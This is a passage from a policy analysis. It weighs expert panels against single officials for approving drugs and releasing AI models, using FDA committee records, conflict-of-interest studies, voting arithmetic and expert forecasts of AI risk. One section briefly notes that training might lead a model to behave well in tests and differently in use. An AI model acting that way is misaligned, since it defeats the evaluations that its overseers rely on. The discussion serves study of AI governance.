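| AMX0035, 2022 | For | For | Approved | Approved | Later trial failed |
| Elevidys, 2023 | For | For | Approved | Approved | Later trial missed its main goal |

A binding committee vote would have stopped or delayed three doubtful approvals, one of which turned out fairly well. It would also have put muraglitazar on the market. Requiring both the committee and the official to approve would have kept all four drugs off the market at first. That rule looks best on this list, although it would have delayed selinexor, but the list contains few good drugs that a second veto could have blocked. Neither rule would have changed the last four decisions, in which the committee and the official made the same mistake or took the same risk.

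Marks extended the approval of Elevidys without a committee vote, so requiring a vote on every major decision might have mattered more in that case than making the vote binding. FDA reviewers had expressed doubts about Elevidys and AMX0035. Giving reviewers a veto would have stopped both drugs, but these cases do not show how many useful drugs it would also stop.

A committee had voted on the drug in all eight decisions, so these cases don't show how well an official would decide without advice. Committee members might also have voted differently if their votes had been binding.

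### Why famous disputes mislead

People remember these cases largely because something went wrong. Brennan observes that approvals against a committee's advice usually get the most attention, although the FDA was more often stricter than the committee in the votes he describes. Suppose officials approve 100 drugs over committees' objections, and 60 turn out well. If journalists cover 5% of the successes and half of the failures, readers will hear about 3 good decisions and 20 bad ones. They will think officials were wrong 87% of the time, when the true figure is 40%.

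Public attention can also make an official's judgment look better than it was. Frances Kelsey, an FDA reviewer, became famous for holding up thalidomide in the early 1960s, once it was found to have caused severe birth defects in thousands of children abroad. Few people would remember a reviewer who had held up a harmless sedative for as long on the same kind of evidence.

Official investigations can have the same problem. The inspector general chose ten of the 24 drugs in the 2025 review because interviewees had already raised concerns about them, and chose the other 14 at random. The finding of three troubling approvals out of 24 therefore can't show how often accelerated approval goes wrong. The inspectors looked for departures from normal practice and did not judge whether the FDA's decisions were right.

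A fairer test would follow every disagreement, including obscure ones. *Disagreements Within the US Food and Drug Administration* (MacGregor, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) provides part of the data for such a test. Among 174 new drugs that the FDA approved from 2011 to 2015, it identifies 12 for which the agency's staff or leaders had disagreed about whether to approve the drug at all. It does not track what happened to those drugs. It also covers only approvals, so it leaves out any drug that an official refused despite the reviewers' support.

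## Conflicts of interest on panels and among officials

Tracking drugs after approval can show that a committee or an official was wrong, but not whether a personal stake influenced the decision. The FDA's committees provide the best evidence on this because members must disclose their financial ties before voting.

### What counts as a conflict

Someone has a conflict of interest when they can influence a decision that might affect their own money, career or personal life. The FDA-commissioned study *Measuring Conflict of Interest and Expertise on FDA Advisory Committees* (Ackerley, Eyraud and Mazzotta, 2007) calls this "a condition rather than a behavior". A committee member who owns shares in a drug's maker has a conflict even if she votes against the drug. Bias is a tendency to lean one way regardless of the evidence, and people can be biased without having a conflict.

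A scientist who has argued for twenty years that a type of drug works may find it hard to change their mind, even with no money at stake. The National Academies' *Ensuring Committee Integrity* treats this "intellectual bias" separately from financial conflicts. Financial disclosure forms do not reveal it, so they would not stop a commissioner from filling a panel with people who already agree with him.

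Knowing people in an industry does not by itself give anyone a stake in the outcome. John Farrar, a neurologist who sat on an FDA panel on painkillers, said the agency would struggle to find good people "who never spoke to a pharmaceutical company", according to the Columbia Journalism Review. But Farrar's own ties went beyond acquaintance, because he had received research support from Pfizer, which made two of the drugs under review.

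The FDA's rules make a similar distinction, according to *FDA Advisory Committees* (2026), a review by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. Federal law generally bars committee members from meetings that could affect their own finances or those of a spouse or child. The FDA can waive the ban if the financial interest is too small to matter or if its need for the member's expertise outweighs the risk from the conflict. Other relationships that might make a reasonable person doubt a member's impartiality are "appearance issues", which require a separate authorisation. The FDA publishes its waivers but not these authorisations. It relies on members to disclose their ties and does not check other sources.

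### Ties and votes

Lurie and colleagues (2006), in *Financial Conflict of Interest Disclosure*, studied transcripts of 221 meetings of FDA drug committees from 2001 to 2004. The study came from Public Citizen, which had threatened to sue the FDA for fuller disclosure. At 73% of the meetings, at least one voter disclosed a financial tie to an affected company, and at 22%, more than half of the regular members did. Members stayed away because of a conflict in only about 1% of cases.

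At 76 meetings, the committee held a suitable vote on a particular drug. Lurie and colleagues recounted these votes without the members who had ties. The margin usually became less favourable to the drug, but the result never changed. Thirty-four of the votes were unanimous, so removing a few members could not have reversed them. Recounting also can't show whether members with ties persuaded others during the discussion.

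When members disagreed, those with any tie were 10% more likely than their colleagues to vote for the drug. Members with ties to a competitor were 20% more likely to do so, even though a competitor would usually prefer the drug to fail. Lurie and colleagues suggest that a tie to any company may indicate a friendlier attitude to the whole industry. They found no clear effect of ties to the drug's own maker, but they had only 11 usable meetings to test this.

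Pham-Kanter (2014), in *Revisiting financial conflicts of interest in FDA advisory committees*, analysed 15,739 votes by 1,379 committee members between 1997 and 2011. Having a financial interest only in the drug's maker multiplied the odds of a favourable vote by 1.49, which would raise a member's chance of voting for the drug from 60% to 69%. Serving on an advisory board for only that company multiplied the odds by 4.97, which would raise the same 60% chance to 88%. Members with ties to both the maker and its competitors were not significantly more likely to support the drug than members with no ties.

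Someone with many clients may have less reason to please any one of them. But the advisory board result may also reflect whom companies invite, since they are more likely to recruit doctors who already like their drugs. The votes alone aren't enough to distinguish the two explanations.

*Conflicts of Interest on Committees of Experts* (Cooper and Golec, 2019) found a consistent but weak link between members' ties and votes for approval under the FDA's definition of a conflict. Under a broader definition, members with ties were less likely to vote for approval. Policy & Medicine describes an earlier study by Cooper and Golec, which found that recommendations from committees with conflicted members more often matched the FDA's decisions and the stock market's predictions. Both comparisons measure agreement, so they do not show that these committees gave better advice.

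Members' ties to companies can change a panel's decision when many members have them and the vote is close. In February 2005, 10 of the 32 members of the painkiller panel had been paid consultants for the drugs' makers. Those 10 voted 9–1 to keep Bextra on the market and 9–1 to let Vioxx return. According to the Columbia Journalism Review, the panel would have voted 12–8 to withdraw Bextra and 14–8 against Vioxx's return without them.

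### One biased vote among nine

Suppose nine people vote on whether to release a model, five votes are enough to release it, and one member will vote for release whatever the evidence. This bias changes the outcome only when the other eight split 4–4 and an honest reading of the evidence would have led the biased member to vote against release. If three or fewer of the others favour release, the panel holds the model back anyway, and if five or more do, it releases the model anyway.

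On a nine-member panel that decides by majority vote, a biased member who always votes for release changes the outcome only when the other eight split evenly. If each of those eight clears a dangerous model 20% of the time and their errors are independent, they split evenly on 4.6% of dangerous models. Replacing an honest member with the biased one raises the share of dangerous models the panel releases from 2.0% to 5.6%. A single official with the same bias would release every dangerous model.

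Most conflicts are much milder than that. The table uses Pham-Kanter's two odds ratios to represent a mild and a strong stake, on the assumption that they would apply to votes on dangerous models:

| Who has the stake | Mild stake (odds × 1.49) | Strong stake (odds × 4.97) | Always favours release |
|---|---|---|---|
| A single official | 27.1% | 55.4% | 100% |
| One panel member of nine | 2.3% | 3.6% | 5.6% |
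| Three of nine | 3.1% | 10.5% | 34.5% |
| All nine | 6.8% | 63.1% | 100% |

*Share of dangerous models released*

A panel greatly reduces the effect of one member's stake, but not of a stake that all its members share. If all nine members have a stake strong enough to make each wrong about a dangerous model more than half the time, their majority vote is wrong more often than a single official with the same stake. If three members always favour release, the panel releases more than the 20% of dangerous models that one honest official would release.

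A higher voting threshold gives more protection against a member biased towards release. If release needs six votes, one member who always favours it raises the wrongful release rate only from 0.3% to 1.0%. But a member with a stake in stopping the release, such as shares in a rival, then needs fewer allies to block a safe model. A single vote can decide the outcome on a real committee, as in the 7–6 vote on eteplirsen.

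### Waivers since 2007

GAO's *FDA Advisory Committees* (2008) counted 1,218 participants in 83 meetings in 2004 and 2006, of whom 16% took part under a waiver or an appearance authorisation. A 2007 law capped the number of waivers and lowered the cap each year. Congress removed the cap in 2012, but waivers remained rare, covering between zero and almost 4% of participants a year from 2015 to 2024, according to GAO's 2026 review. The two counts are not quite comparable, because the 16% includes authorisations.

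Conflicts are more common in some fields than in others. Between June 2018 and September 2024, the FDA granted 51 waivers to members of the 17 drug committees that do not specialise in opioids. The cancer committee accounted for 24 of these waivers and for 57 of the 123 recusals, in which a member did not take part because of a conflict.

Outsiders can't tell whether the FDA applies its rules consistently. Until 2019 it published a ten-step method for deciding whether a panel member had a conflict of interest and, if so, whether the member could still take part. The FDA withdrew that guidance to update it. GAO found that it had not published a replacement by March 2026, although a 2012 law requires one. The health department has agreed to set a timetable.

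In April 2025 the FDA announced that employees of the companies it regulates would no longer serve as committee members where the law allowed it to exclude them. A 1997 law requires some committees to include industry representatives. These representatives had never had a vote, but excluding them may still matter because they could influence voting members during discussion. In BioSpace's *Banning Industry From FDA Adcomms Won’t ‘Move the Needle Much’*, Kanter says that the industry ties of scientific members are the more important and perhaps more difficult problem.

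The FDA also promised a larger role for patients and caregivers, but patients' representatives can have industry ties too. Kanter and Mankowitz (2026), in *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives*, examined 234 voting meetings from 2013 to 2022. At 38% of them, a patient or consumer representative was active in an advocacy group that received money from drug companies. At 11%, the maker of the drug under review was one of the donors. The representatives often did not disclose these affiliations at the meeting. The FDA's form covers them in a section headed "Other Involvements", which takes up about 2% of the form. The study did not test whether the ties influenced votes.

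Scientific members' financial ties can also go undisclosed. KFF Health News' *Ten Doctors on FDA Panel Reviewing Abbott Heart Device Had Financial Ties* reports that most members of one device committee had received payments from Abbott or done research it funded. The FDA did not disclose the payments when the committee met, although a federal database listed them.

### What exclusion costs

The case against excluding everyone with a tie to a company holds only if companies hire the best experts, the FDA can't find equally good people without ties, and losing expertise harms a committee's advice more than keeping the conflicts would.

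There is some evidence that companies and the FDA want the same people. Ackerley and colleagues scored 124 committee members on their years of experience, years of clinical practice, publications and citations. The 32 members with conflict-of-interest waivers averaged 0.40 on this index, compared with 0.31 for the rest. A typical member would need about 14 more years of experience or 260 more publications to raise their score by that much. However, the index measures seniority more than knowledge of a particular drug, and the highest scorer had no waiver. The size of a member's financial interest was unrelated to expertise, so the FDA could probably exclude people with the largest stakes without losing much expertise.

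The evidence on whether the FDA could replace members who have conflicts of interest is mixed. In about 88 hours, Ackerley and colleagues found 70 candidates to replace 17 members with waivers. Nearly all the candidates scored at least as high as the average member with a waiver, but many would probably have needed waivers too. Nobody asked them whether they would serve, so the study doesn't show how many seats the FDA could have filled. Lurie and colleagues found that seven of 16 committees kept the share of participants with ties at or below 20%, which suggests the FDA can find experts without ties in at least some fields. In 2008 GAO noted that the FDA considered word of mouth its most effective way to recruit members, and that wider outreach might have made recruitment easier. Empty seats would be weak evidence of a shortage, since the FDA's recent efforts to hold fewer meetings could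 also have left seats unfilled.

Nobody has shown that committees gave worse advice after they lost expertise. Cooper and Golec found that members' average expertise fell sharply after the 2007 law, while votes for approval rose. More votes for approval could mean more mistakes or fewer. The committees had also begun voting simultaneously that summer, which may have caused the change in votes instead. Chan and Markou found that new boxed warnings fell after the switch to simultaneous voting, which is hard to reconcile with serious harm from lost expertise.

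Still, excluding experts with conflicts of interest can make a panel less accurate. In the nine-member example, a mild stake raises a member's error rate on dangerous models from 20% to 27%, so the panel would do worse if it replaced that member with someone who has no stake but misses 35% of dangerous models. A committee can sometimes keep the expertise by letting an expert with a conflict speak but not vote. The FDA does this with guest speakers, and it used to grant some members waivers that covered only the discussion. The expert may still sway the voting members, but they can at least question what the expert says.

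### Rewards that come later

Disclosures made before a meeting cannot cover payments that companies make afterward. Science (2018) traced money received by 107 doctors who had voted on 28 drugs that the FDA approved between 2008 and 2014. From 2013 to 2016, 40 of them received more than $10,000 in payments or research support from the drugs' makers or competitors, and seven received more than $1 million.

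These payments don't show that companies were rewarding favourable votes. A leading heart specialist will attract consulting work and research money however he votes, and Science did not compare advisers who supported the drugs with those who opposed them. Some of the money also went to universities for large trials. But even without a promise, an adviser can know that companies may be useful to him later. European regulators have stricter rules on current and past ties, but they too have no policy on payments after service.

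Science also found signs that the FDA had missed ties that already existed. Eleven of the 17 advisers who later received the most money had reported support from competing companies in journal articles published around the time they served. Five of the 11 had also reported support from the maker of a drug they reviewed. The FDA had not publicly noted any of these ties.

FDA officials can also go on to work for the companies they regulate. A 2016 study in The BMJ, described by Science, followed 55 FDA reviewers of cancer and blood drugs. Of the 26 who left the agency, 15 later worked or consulted for the industry. Science found that of 16 medical reviewers who had worked on the 28 drugs and left for new jobs, 11 were working or consulting for companies they had recently regulated. Thomas Laughren, who had signed approvals for the antipsychotic Seroquel and similar drugs, set up a consultancy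 whose clients included Seroquel's maker. He apparently broke no rule. Former senior officials may not represent a company before the FDA on the specific matters they handled, sometimes for a year or two and sometimes permanently, but they can still work for it.

Neither count shows that the hope of a job changed a decision. A test would have to compare the decisions of reviewers who later joined the industry with those of reviewers who did not. The hope of a job could even make reviewers stricter, since a company may prefer to hire someone with a reputation for rigour.

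A political appointee has a different career stake, because keeping the job may depend on pleasing a president or a cabinet secretary. Selling shares does not remove that stake. The health secretary or the commissioner can also remove committee members for good cause, but replacing most of a committee is harder to do quietly than replacing one person. It is easier to check one official's investments and require their sale than to do the same for nine part-time advisers, but any stake that the screening misses in a single official affects the whole decision.

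### Stakes in AI decisions

AI companies commonly pay employees partly in shares or options, so every member of an internal safety panel may have a stake in the company's success. In January 2025 the FDA required a waiver for a committee member whose shares in two competing firms were worth between $25,000 and $50,000, less than 5% of that person's investments. An employee on an AI company's panel may have most of their savings in that company. A panel whose members all have a stake in the company belongs in the bottom row of the table, where voting reduces the influence of that stake least.

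Owning shares in a company doesn't always give someone a reason to favour a release, because a disaster could also ruin the company. But shareholders can't lose more than the company is worth. Suppose a release would add $10 billion to the value of a company worth $500 billion, with a 1% chance of a disaster that destroys the company and does $2 trillion of damage to everyone else. The shareholders' expected loss from the disaster is about $5 billion, so they have a financial reason to favour the release, although the expected damage to others is $20 billion.

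Panel members may also owe their seats to the person they advise, as members of OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group do. Paying them in cash instead of shares would not remove this conflict of interest. If the chief executive plainly wants a launch, all the members face the same pressure, so they may all make the same mistake. Insiders can still decide against an immediate commercial gain, as OpenAI did when it held back GPT-6.1 Astra.

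Outside evaluators can depend on a developer for fees, access, or both. The four organisations that OpenAI admitted in November 2026 need the company's cooperation to examine its unreleased models and internal monitoring. An evaluator that fears losing this access may soften its criticism even if it receives no money. Pham-Kanter's results suggest that an evaluator that works with several developers would be less inclined to favour any one of them, although evidence about doctors can't establish this for AI evaluators.

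The FRONTIER Act, a bill from Representative Lori Trahan, would do more about verifiers' access to developers' records than about the fees developers pay them. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Trahan's office, the July 2026 version would require each of the largest developers to retain an independent verification organisation. The verifier could see unredacted records at any time, so it would not depend on the developer's goodwill. If it concluded that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. But the developer would still choose which licensed verifier to retain, and a verifier with a reputation for raising alarms might lose business to a more accommodating one. The bill would require GAO to report every year on whether verifiers were independent of the industry. Trahan has since revised the bill, and Congress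 has not passed it.

The July version would also give individual officials a great deal of power. An under secretary appointed by the Secretary of Commerce would license the verifiers, and the Secretary could suspend a model after a written finding of imminent catastrophic risk. A developer could challenge a suspension at a hearing and in court, which gives some protection against an official who favours its rivals. The summary describes no similar way to challenge a Secretary who declines to act because of ties to the developer. Federal conflict-of-interest law would cover the officials' current investments, but it would not stop them from hoping for a job with one of the few companies they regulate.

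## Whether the drug evidence applies to AI releases

Much of the case for putting panels in charge of AI releases rests on an analogy with drugs, because drug committees have left a long public record and release panels have left almost none. The argument runs as follows:

1. Approving a drug and releasing an AI model both mean weighing likely benefits against a small chance of severe harm.
2. Both decisions depend on technical evidence that the maker supplies.
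3. Outside panels improve decisions about drugs.
4. Outside panels would therefore improve decisions about AI models.

Even if the first three statements are true, the conclusion follows only if whatever makes panels useful for drug decisions is also present in AI releases. The claim that panels improve drug decisions is only partly established. Committees were right in some disputes with the FDA and wrong in others. The FDA also chooses which drugs they review, so nobody can fairly compare those drugs with the rest.

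### Benefits and harms

A drug treats a particular disease, while an AI model has thousands of uses. A drug's side effects also mostly harm people who take it, whereas the victims of an AI model's misuse may never have used it. Drug committees include patients' representatives, who can tell the other members how much risk patients would accept for a chance of getting better. Nobody could do the same for everyone whom a cyberattack or an epidemic might harm.

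Drug reviewers also know roughly what to look for. Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, give the example of liver damage, which doctors have studied for decades and can measure in standard ways. They argue that experts may be unable to estimate how likely AI's possible harms are, or even to list them. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, still found no stable scientific consensus in the field, and reported that most organisations do not systematically list the ways people could misuse their systems.

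This difference doesn't clearly favour a single official. Several people with different backgrounds will probably think of more possible harms than one person, which is a good reason to consult them. But majority votes improve accuracy only when members are right more often than not, and nobody has shown that experts are when they judge harms that have never happened.

### Trials and capability tests

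Drug committees usually read the results of controlled trials, in which researchers give a drug to randomly chosen patients and compare them with the rest. Release panels mostly read the scores of capability tests, which can miss abilities that the testers failed to draw out. Carpenter and Ezell add that training might lead a model to behave well in tests and differently in use, whereas a pill has the same chemistry in a trial as in a pharmacy. Testers also tend to look for dangers that people have already imagined. Before the 2008 financial crisis, for example, banks' stress tests did not include a severe enough fall in house prices.

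Researchers can run controlled trials of some AI dangers. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of 153 people with little laboratory experience. They were randomly assigned to use either the internet alone or the internet plus the leading AI models of mid-2025, without their safety filters. Over eight weeks, they tried to grow human cells, assemble DNA and produce a virus, the core steps in making a virus from its genetic sequence. Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three steps (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

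Because so few people finished, the trial's result is statistically compatible with anything from AI help cutting the completion rate by three-quarters to multiplying it by 2.6. The group with AI help did better on four of the five tasks. An analysis that pooled the tasks put the likely improvement at about 1.4 times, but could not rule out no improvement.

A panel could still learn more from this trial than from written tests, on which leading models had already outperformed experts. But Hong and colleagues published it nearly eight months after the first laboratory session. AI models often last only 10 to 15 months, according to *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe*, an essay in Out of Control, a newsletter that opposes AI licensing. A release panel could therefore rarely wait for such a trial.

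Drug companies and AI developers both supply the evidence about their own products, but the FDA has far more control over drug evidence than regulators have over AI evidence. A company must register a drug with the FDA before testing it on people, so the agency knows which trials are under way. Carpenter and Ezell note that AI developers disclose their tests inconsistently and may not document some of them at all. But the FDA's control has gaps. Five years after it approved a group of new drugs in 2008, companies had fulfilled only 26 of their 85 commitments to do further studies.

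Carpenter and Ezell define FDA-style regulation as required testing combined with the power to refuse a product. Companies do more tests than they otherwise would, because a refusal keeps them out of the market. An advisory committee is a small part of that system. If an AI company copied the committee without the rest, its panel would review whatever tests the company had chosen to run, and the record of drug committees would be a poor guide to how well the panel would decide.

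### Time and later correction

An ordinary FDA review takes 10 to 12 months. President Trump signed an executive order on frontier models on 2 June 2026, and Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (2026) advises developers to plan for up to 30 days of voluntary government access. If a model stays in use for 10 to 15 months, a 30-day review takes up 7–10% of that time, while a review as long as the FDA's could take up most or all of it.

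A short deadline isn't necessarily a reason to choose a single official over a panel. FDA committees typically spend only a day on a drug, and nine reviewers can read a report at the same time. The deadline mainly limits how much evidence can be gathered. When a drug committee finds a gap in the evidence, the FDA can ask for another trial and decide a year or two later, but an AI release panel with 30 days may have to decide without the missing study.

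A mistaken AI release can be easier to correct than a mistaken drug approval if the model runs only on the company's own servers, but much harder if people have downloaded the weights. The drug evidence is least useful for decisions to make weights downloadable, because a panel has only one chance to get such a decision right.

Carpenter and Ezell point to two further differences between drugs and AI models. A drug's molecule stays the same after approval, but other companies and users can retrain a model or connect it to new tools, so the model in use may differ from the one a panel judged. A shelved drug is also unlikely to hurt anyone, whereas thieves could steal the weights of an unreleased model. Withholding a model may therefore protect the public less than refusing to approve a drug does.

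### Secrecy and past decisions

FDA committees deliberate and vote in public, but government reviews of AI models are largely secret. The June order provides for classified tests, and Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), a law firm, describes nondisclosure requirements for the models under review. The White House finalised its testing framework in August 2026 but had not published it as of 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

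Some secrecy is justified, because a detailed account of how a model breaks into networks would help attackers. But secrecy means fewer people can serve on a panel, and it prevents the kind of outside research that has measured herding and conflicts of interest at the FDA. It can also hide political pressure. In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) said that staff at the Commerce Department's centre for AI safety were reporting informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about their independence.

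Researchers also have far fewer AI decisions to study. FDA committees have voted on hundreds of drugs, while OpenAI rated a model Critical for the first time in September 2026. Suppose a release panel and an official disagree in 14% of cases, and the panel is right in 70% of those. Researchers would need about 50 disagreements in which they knew the right answer to have an 80% chance of distinguishing the panel's record from luck by the usual statistical standard. That would take about 350 decisions, or 35 years at a company that makes ten a year.

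Combining the records of several companies would help, but only if their decisions are comparable. Researchers can pool trial results from thousands of patients because all of them took the same drug. Findings from an incident with one AI model may not apply to the next.

### Proposals for an FDA for AI

Proposals for an "FDA for AI" have mostly been about whether the government should be able to stop a release. They usually don't specify whether a panel or one person would decide, though at the FDA an official does.

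*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) listed licences for frontier models as one option. It argued that dangerous capabilities can appear unexpectedly and spread quickly, and that companies' own rules were unlikely to be enough. Its authors included staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

That December, the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research institute, published a fuller proposal based on 20 expert interviews and a review of earlier work. *Safe before sale* (2023) found that general-purpose AI models are at least as complex as the FDA's highest-risk class of medical devices, and potentially as dangerous. It recommended requiring developers to prove their models safe to a regulator before selling them, with outside audits as part of the process.

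The Ada Lovelace Institute also acknowledged several problems. Compliance costs could favour large companies, the FDA assesses products for narrow uses, and a regulator may come to depend on the industry's own experts. To counter that dependence, the institute proposed building up a body of independent experts and giving affected people a say, possibly through representative panels or juries.

The AI Now Institute (2024), an American research group, was more doubtful. It thought that the FDA's approach suited particular applications of AI, where reviewers can check whether a product is safe and works. It doubted that anyone could identify all the possible harms of the underlying general-purpose models in advance, and suggested that the regulation of systemic risk in finance might be a better guide for them. An expert panel therefore faces a question much like an FDA committee's when it judges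 an AI tool for reading X-rays, but not when it judges a general-purpose model.

In August 2024, *Certified Safe* argued for seriously considering approval rules for frontier models, but recommended several preparatory steps before any government imposed them.

The idea returned in 2026, when Kevin Hassett, director of the White House's National Economic Council, said the administration was considering releasing advanced models only after they had been "proven safe", "just like an FDA drug". Out of Control replied that the FDA's caution has caused many deaths. The agency approved the heart drug propranolol in 1968, three years after it became available in Europe, and did not approve it for high blood pressure and angina until 1978. The essay argues that officials take the blame when a drug does harm, but not when people die waiting for one. It also argues that requiring approval for tools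 that produce speech may be unconstitutional.

The essay compares the 10 to 15 years it takes to develop a drug with the 10 to 15 months that an AI model lasts. The comparison exaggerates the delay regulators cause, because the FDA's review is usually only the last year or so of a drug's development. The essay's argument about blame is stronger, but it is more an argument against cautious officials than against panels. When FDA officials and their committees disagreed, the officials were at first usually stricter, so binding committee votes would have sped up more approvals than they blocked.

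*Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that the order Trump signed in June required no licence or clearance for new models. He had postponed a broader version in May. By July, the administration was considering an independent regulator with industry input, according to *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (Claims Journal, 2026). The regulator would be similar to FINRA, the body through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves. The proposal borrowed from finance, as the AI Now Institute had suggested, but it drew on an industry's supervision of its own members rather than on the regulation of systemic risk.

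In *The AI Regulatory Commission*, Sunstein (2026) favours giving the decision to a commission of perhaps five members with a chair, rather than to an agency with a single head, because a commission deliberates more and has more perspectives among its leaders. He calls these ideas preliminary. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that in December 2026 Congress was considering a bill to require approval before an advanced model's release.

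### How well experts judge AI

A panel's value depends on how well experts judge AI, whatever the legal arrangement, and their recent record is poor in some important respects. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* describes a 2025 study of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 forecasters with strong records. They estimated the risk that humans would cause an epidemic in 2028 that killed more than 100,000 people. The median expert estimated 0.3% a year, or 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists on a test of troubleshooting laboratory experiments.

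Most participants did not expect AI to do this until after 2030. Tests soon showed that OpenAI's o3 model could already do it in April 2025. By the median expert's own reasoning, the risk was therefore about five times the baseline estimate. Recruiting more experts would not have corrected the mistake, because most participants had made it.

The experts also thought that safeguards could remove most of the added risk. The median expert put the annual risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus, but at 0.4% if AI companies also prevented users from bypassing their models' restrictions and the law required sellers of synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders. A release panel could judge a model's capability correctly but still badly misjudge its safeguards.

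Experts made the opposite mistake about how much AI would help novices in a laboratory. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict the results of Hong and colleagues' trial. The table gives the median predictions for the share of novices who would complete all three core tasks:

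| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All 77 respondents | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists knew the most about the work, but their predictions were the furthest from the result, perhaps because people who have practised a technique for years forget how hard it is to learn. The groups were small, so some of the difference between them may be due to chance.

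In the two studies, experts underestimated AI on a written test and overestimated it in a laboratory, so a panel can't correct its errors by assuming that AI is more dangerous than its members think.

Respondents also disagreed widely about the final risk. Before they saw the trial's results, the middle half of their estimates for a major human-caused outbreak in 2028 ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range. A company could get almost any answer it wanted by choosing its panelists. The range narrowed considerably after respondents learned the results and saw each other's forecasts, but that doesn't necessarily mean their estimates became more accurate.

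Forecasters mostly underestimated the general pace of AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of predictions, including his own. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts underestimated it less. Todd's forecast was bolder than most, but he expected AI to score only 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026, and it had reached 94% by September. In December 2024, the median estimate among more than 1,000 AI researchers was that AI would not solve a famous open problem in mathematics until about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI published a computer-checked solution that its AI had found to one such problem, the Navier–Stokes problem.

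Forecasts over shorter periods have sometimes been accurate. The research group Epoch AI found that the median forecast for 2025 was nearly exact on FrontierMath and fairly close on several other tests. The main exception was a cybersecurity test, on which forecasters underestimated progress by 20 percentage points. This error is worrying because cybersecurity is one of the dangerous capabilities that companies track.

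A release panel has an easier task than most of these forecasters in one respect, because it can test an existing model. But it still has to predict what people will learn to do with the model after its release, and whether high test scores will lead to real harm. The closest evidence on the second question comes from the experts' predictions about the laboratory trial, which were poor.

### Shared error and company leaders

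Shared error can remove most of a panel's advantage over one person, as in the earlier calculations with correlated reviewers. Suppose nine experts estimate a risk. All of them are off by 20 percentage points in the same direction, and each also makes an independent error of typically 15 points. One expert is then typically off by √(20² + 15²), or 25 points, and the average of all nine is off by 20.6. Without the shared error, one expert would be off by 15 points and the average by 5. An official with the same independent error but only half the shared error would typically be off by 18 points, which is more accurate than the panel.

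Who sits on a panel can therefore matter more than its size. In the laboratory forecasts, the median superforecaster overestimated the result for the group with AI by 11 points, and the median virologist overestimated it by 35. A company could have improved its estimate far more by consulting superforecasters than by adding virologists. But superforecasters did worse than AI experts at predicting AI progress, so a panel that relied only on them would have a different weakness.

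Company leaders did better than any of these groups in Todd's comparison. They were slightly too optimistic about the speed of progress, and Todd thinks that anyone who expected their six-month predictions to take 6 to 18 months would have done pretty well. This is some evidence for letting a chief executive judge what AI will soon be able to do. It is much weaker evidence for letting a chief executive decide on releases, because Todd did not score anyone's judgement of safeguards or of the chance of severe harm.

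The leaders' advantage may also have come from their position. They can see unreleased models and research plans. They also have a commercial reason to predict fast progress, which made their forecasts look good in a period when progress was fast. *AI 2027*, a scenario that forecasters outside the companies published in 2025, was also among the most accurate predictions, with events moving at 70–90% of the speed it described. If early access explains much of the leaders' success, a panel could gain some of that advantage by seeing the same models.

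## Responsibility, speed and political control

People might prefer a panel to a single official, or the reverse, even if both made equally good decisions. A single official can act within hours and, with no vote to blame, can be held responsible for a bad decision. A panel's members are harder to pressure, bribe or replace all at once, and their votes leave a record of who objected. Each of these advantages depends on conditions that were often missing when the US government intervened in AI releases in 2026.

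### Who answers for the result

Having to answer for a decision doesn't always make people decide better. In a 1999 review of the experiments, the psychologists Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock found that people think hardest when they learn, before forming an opinion, that they will have to justify it to a well-informed audience that cares how they reached it and whose views they don't know. People who have already committed themselves to a choice tend to put their effort into defending it. Having to explain a launch to the board afterwards will therefore probably improve a chief executive's decision less than knowing beforehand that outside experts will examine the reasoning.

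People can feel less responsible for a decision when they make it in a group. In an experiment by Armin Falk, Thomas Neuber and Nora Szech (2020), participants could take money, but a mouse would be killed if they did. Some decided alone, while others were in groups of eight, where all eight mice died if even one member took the money. A larger share of people took the money in the groups, where each could think that somebody else would probably do it anyway.

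When a panel can release a model on one vote, its members have the excuse that they could not have stopped the release. They don't have this excuse when release requires every vote, because any member could have stopped it. Under majority rule, whether they have it depends on the margin. After a 9–0 vote, no single member could have prevented the release by voting differently, but after a 5–4 vote, each of the five could have.

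Outsiders seem to reason similarly. In an experiment by Björn Bartling, Urs Fischbacher and Simeon Schudy (2015), people who could punish voters for approving an unfair division of money punished the one who cast the deciding vote more than the rest. Some voters also seemed to try to avoid casting the deciding vote. A panel member who fears blame therefore has a reason to prefer a lopsided result.

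A named official is accountable only if someone can dismiss, fine or sue them. But a superior who can dismiss an official for a bad decision can also dismiss them for a good decision that the superior dislikes. Making an official more accountable to a president or chief executive therefore gives that superior more control over the decision.

### Panels that hide their disagreements

A formal model by the economists Bauke Visser and Otto Swank, in *On Committees of Experts* (2007), gives reason to doubt that panels leave a useful record of dissent. Committee members in the model want to make a good decision and to look well informed. They share what they know in private, and outsiders judge them by what the committee then does and says. Members who judge evidence well tend to reach the same conclusion, so public disagreement reveals that at least one member has misread the evidence.

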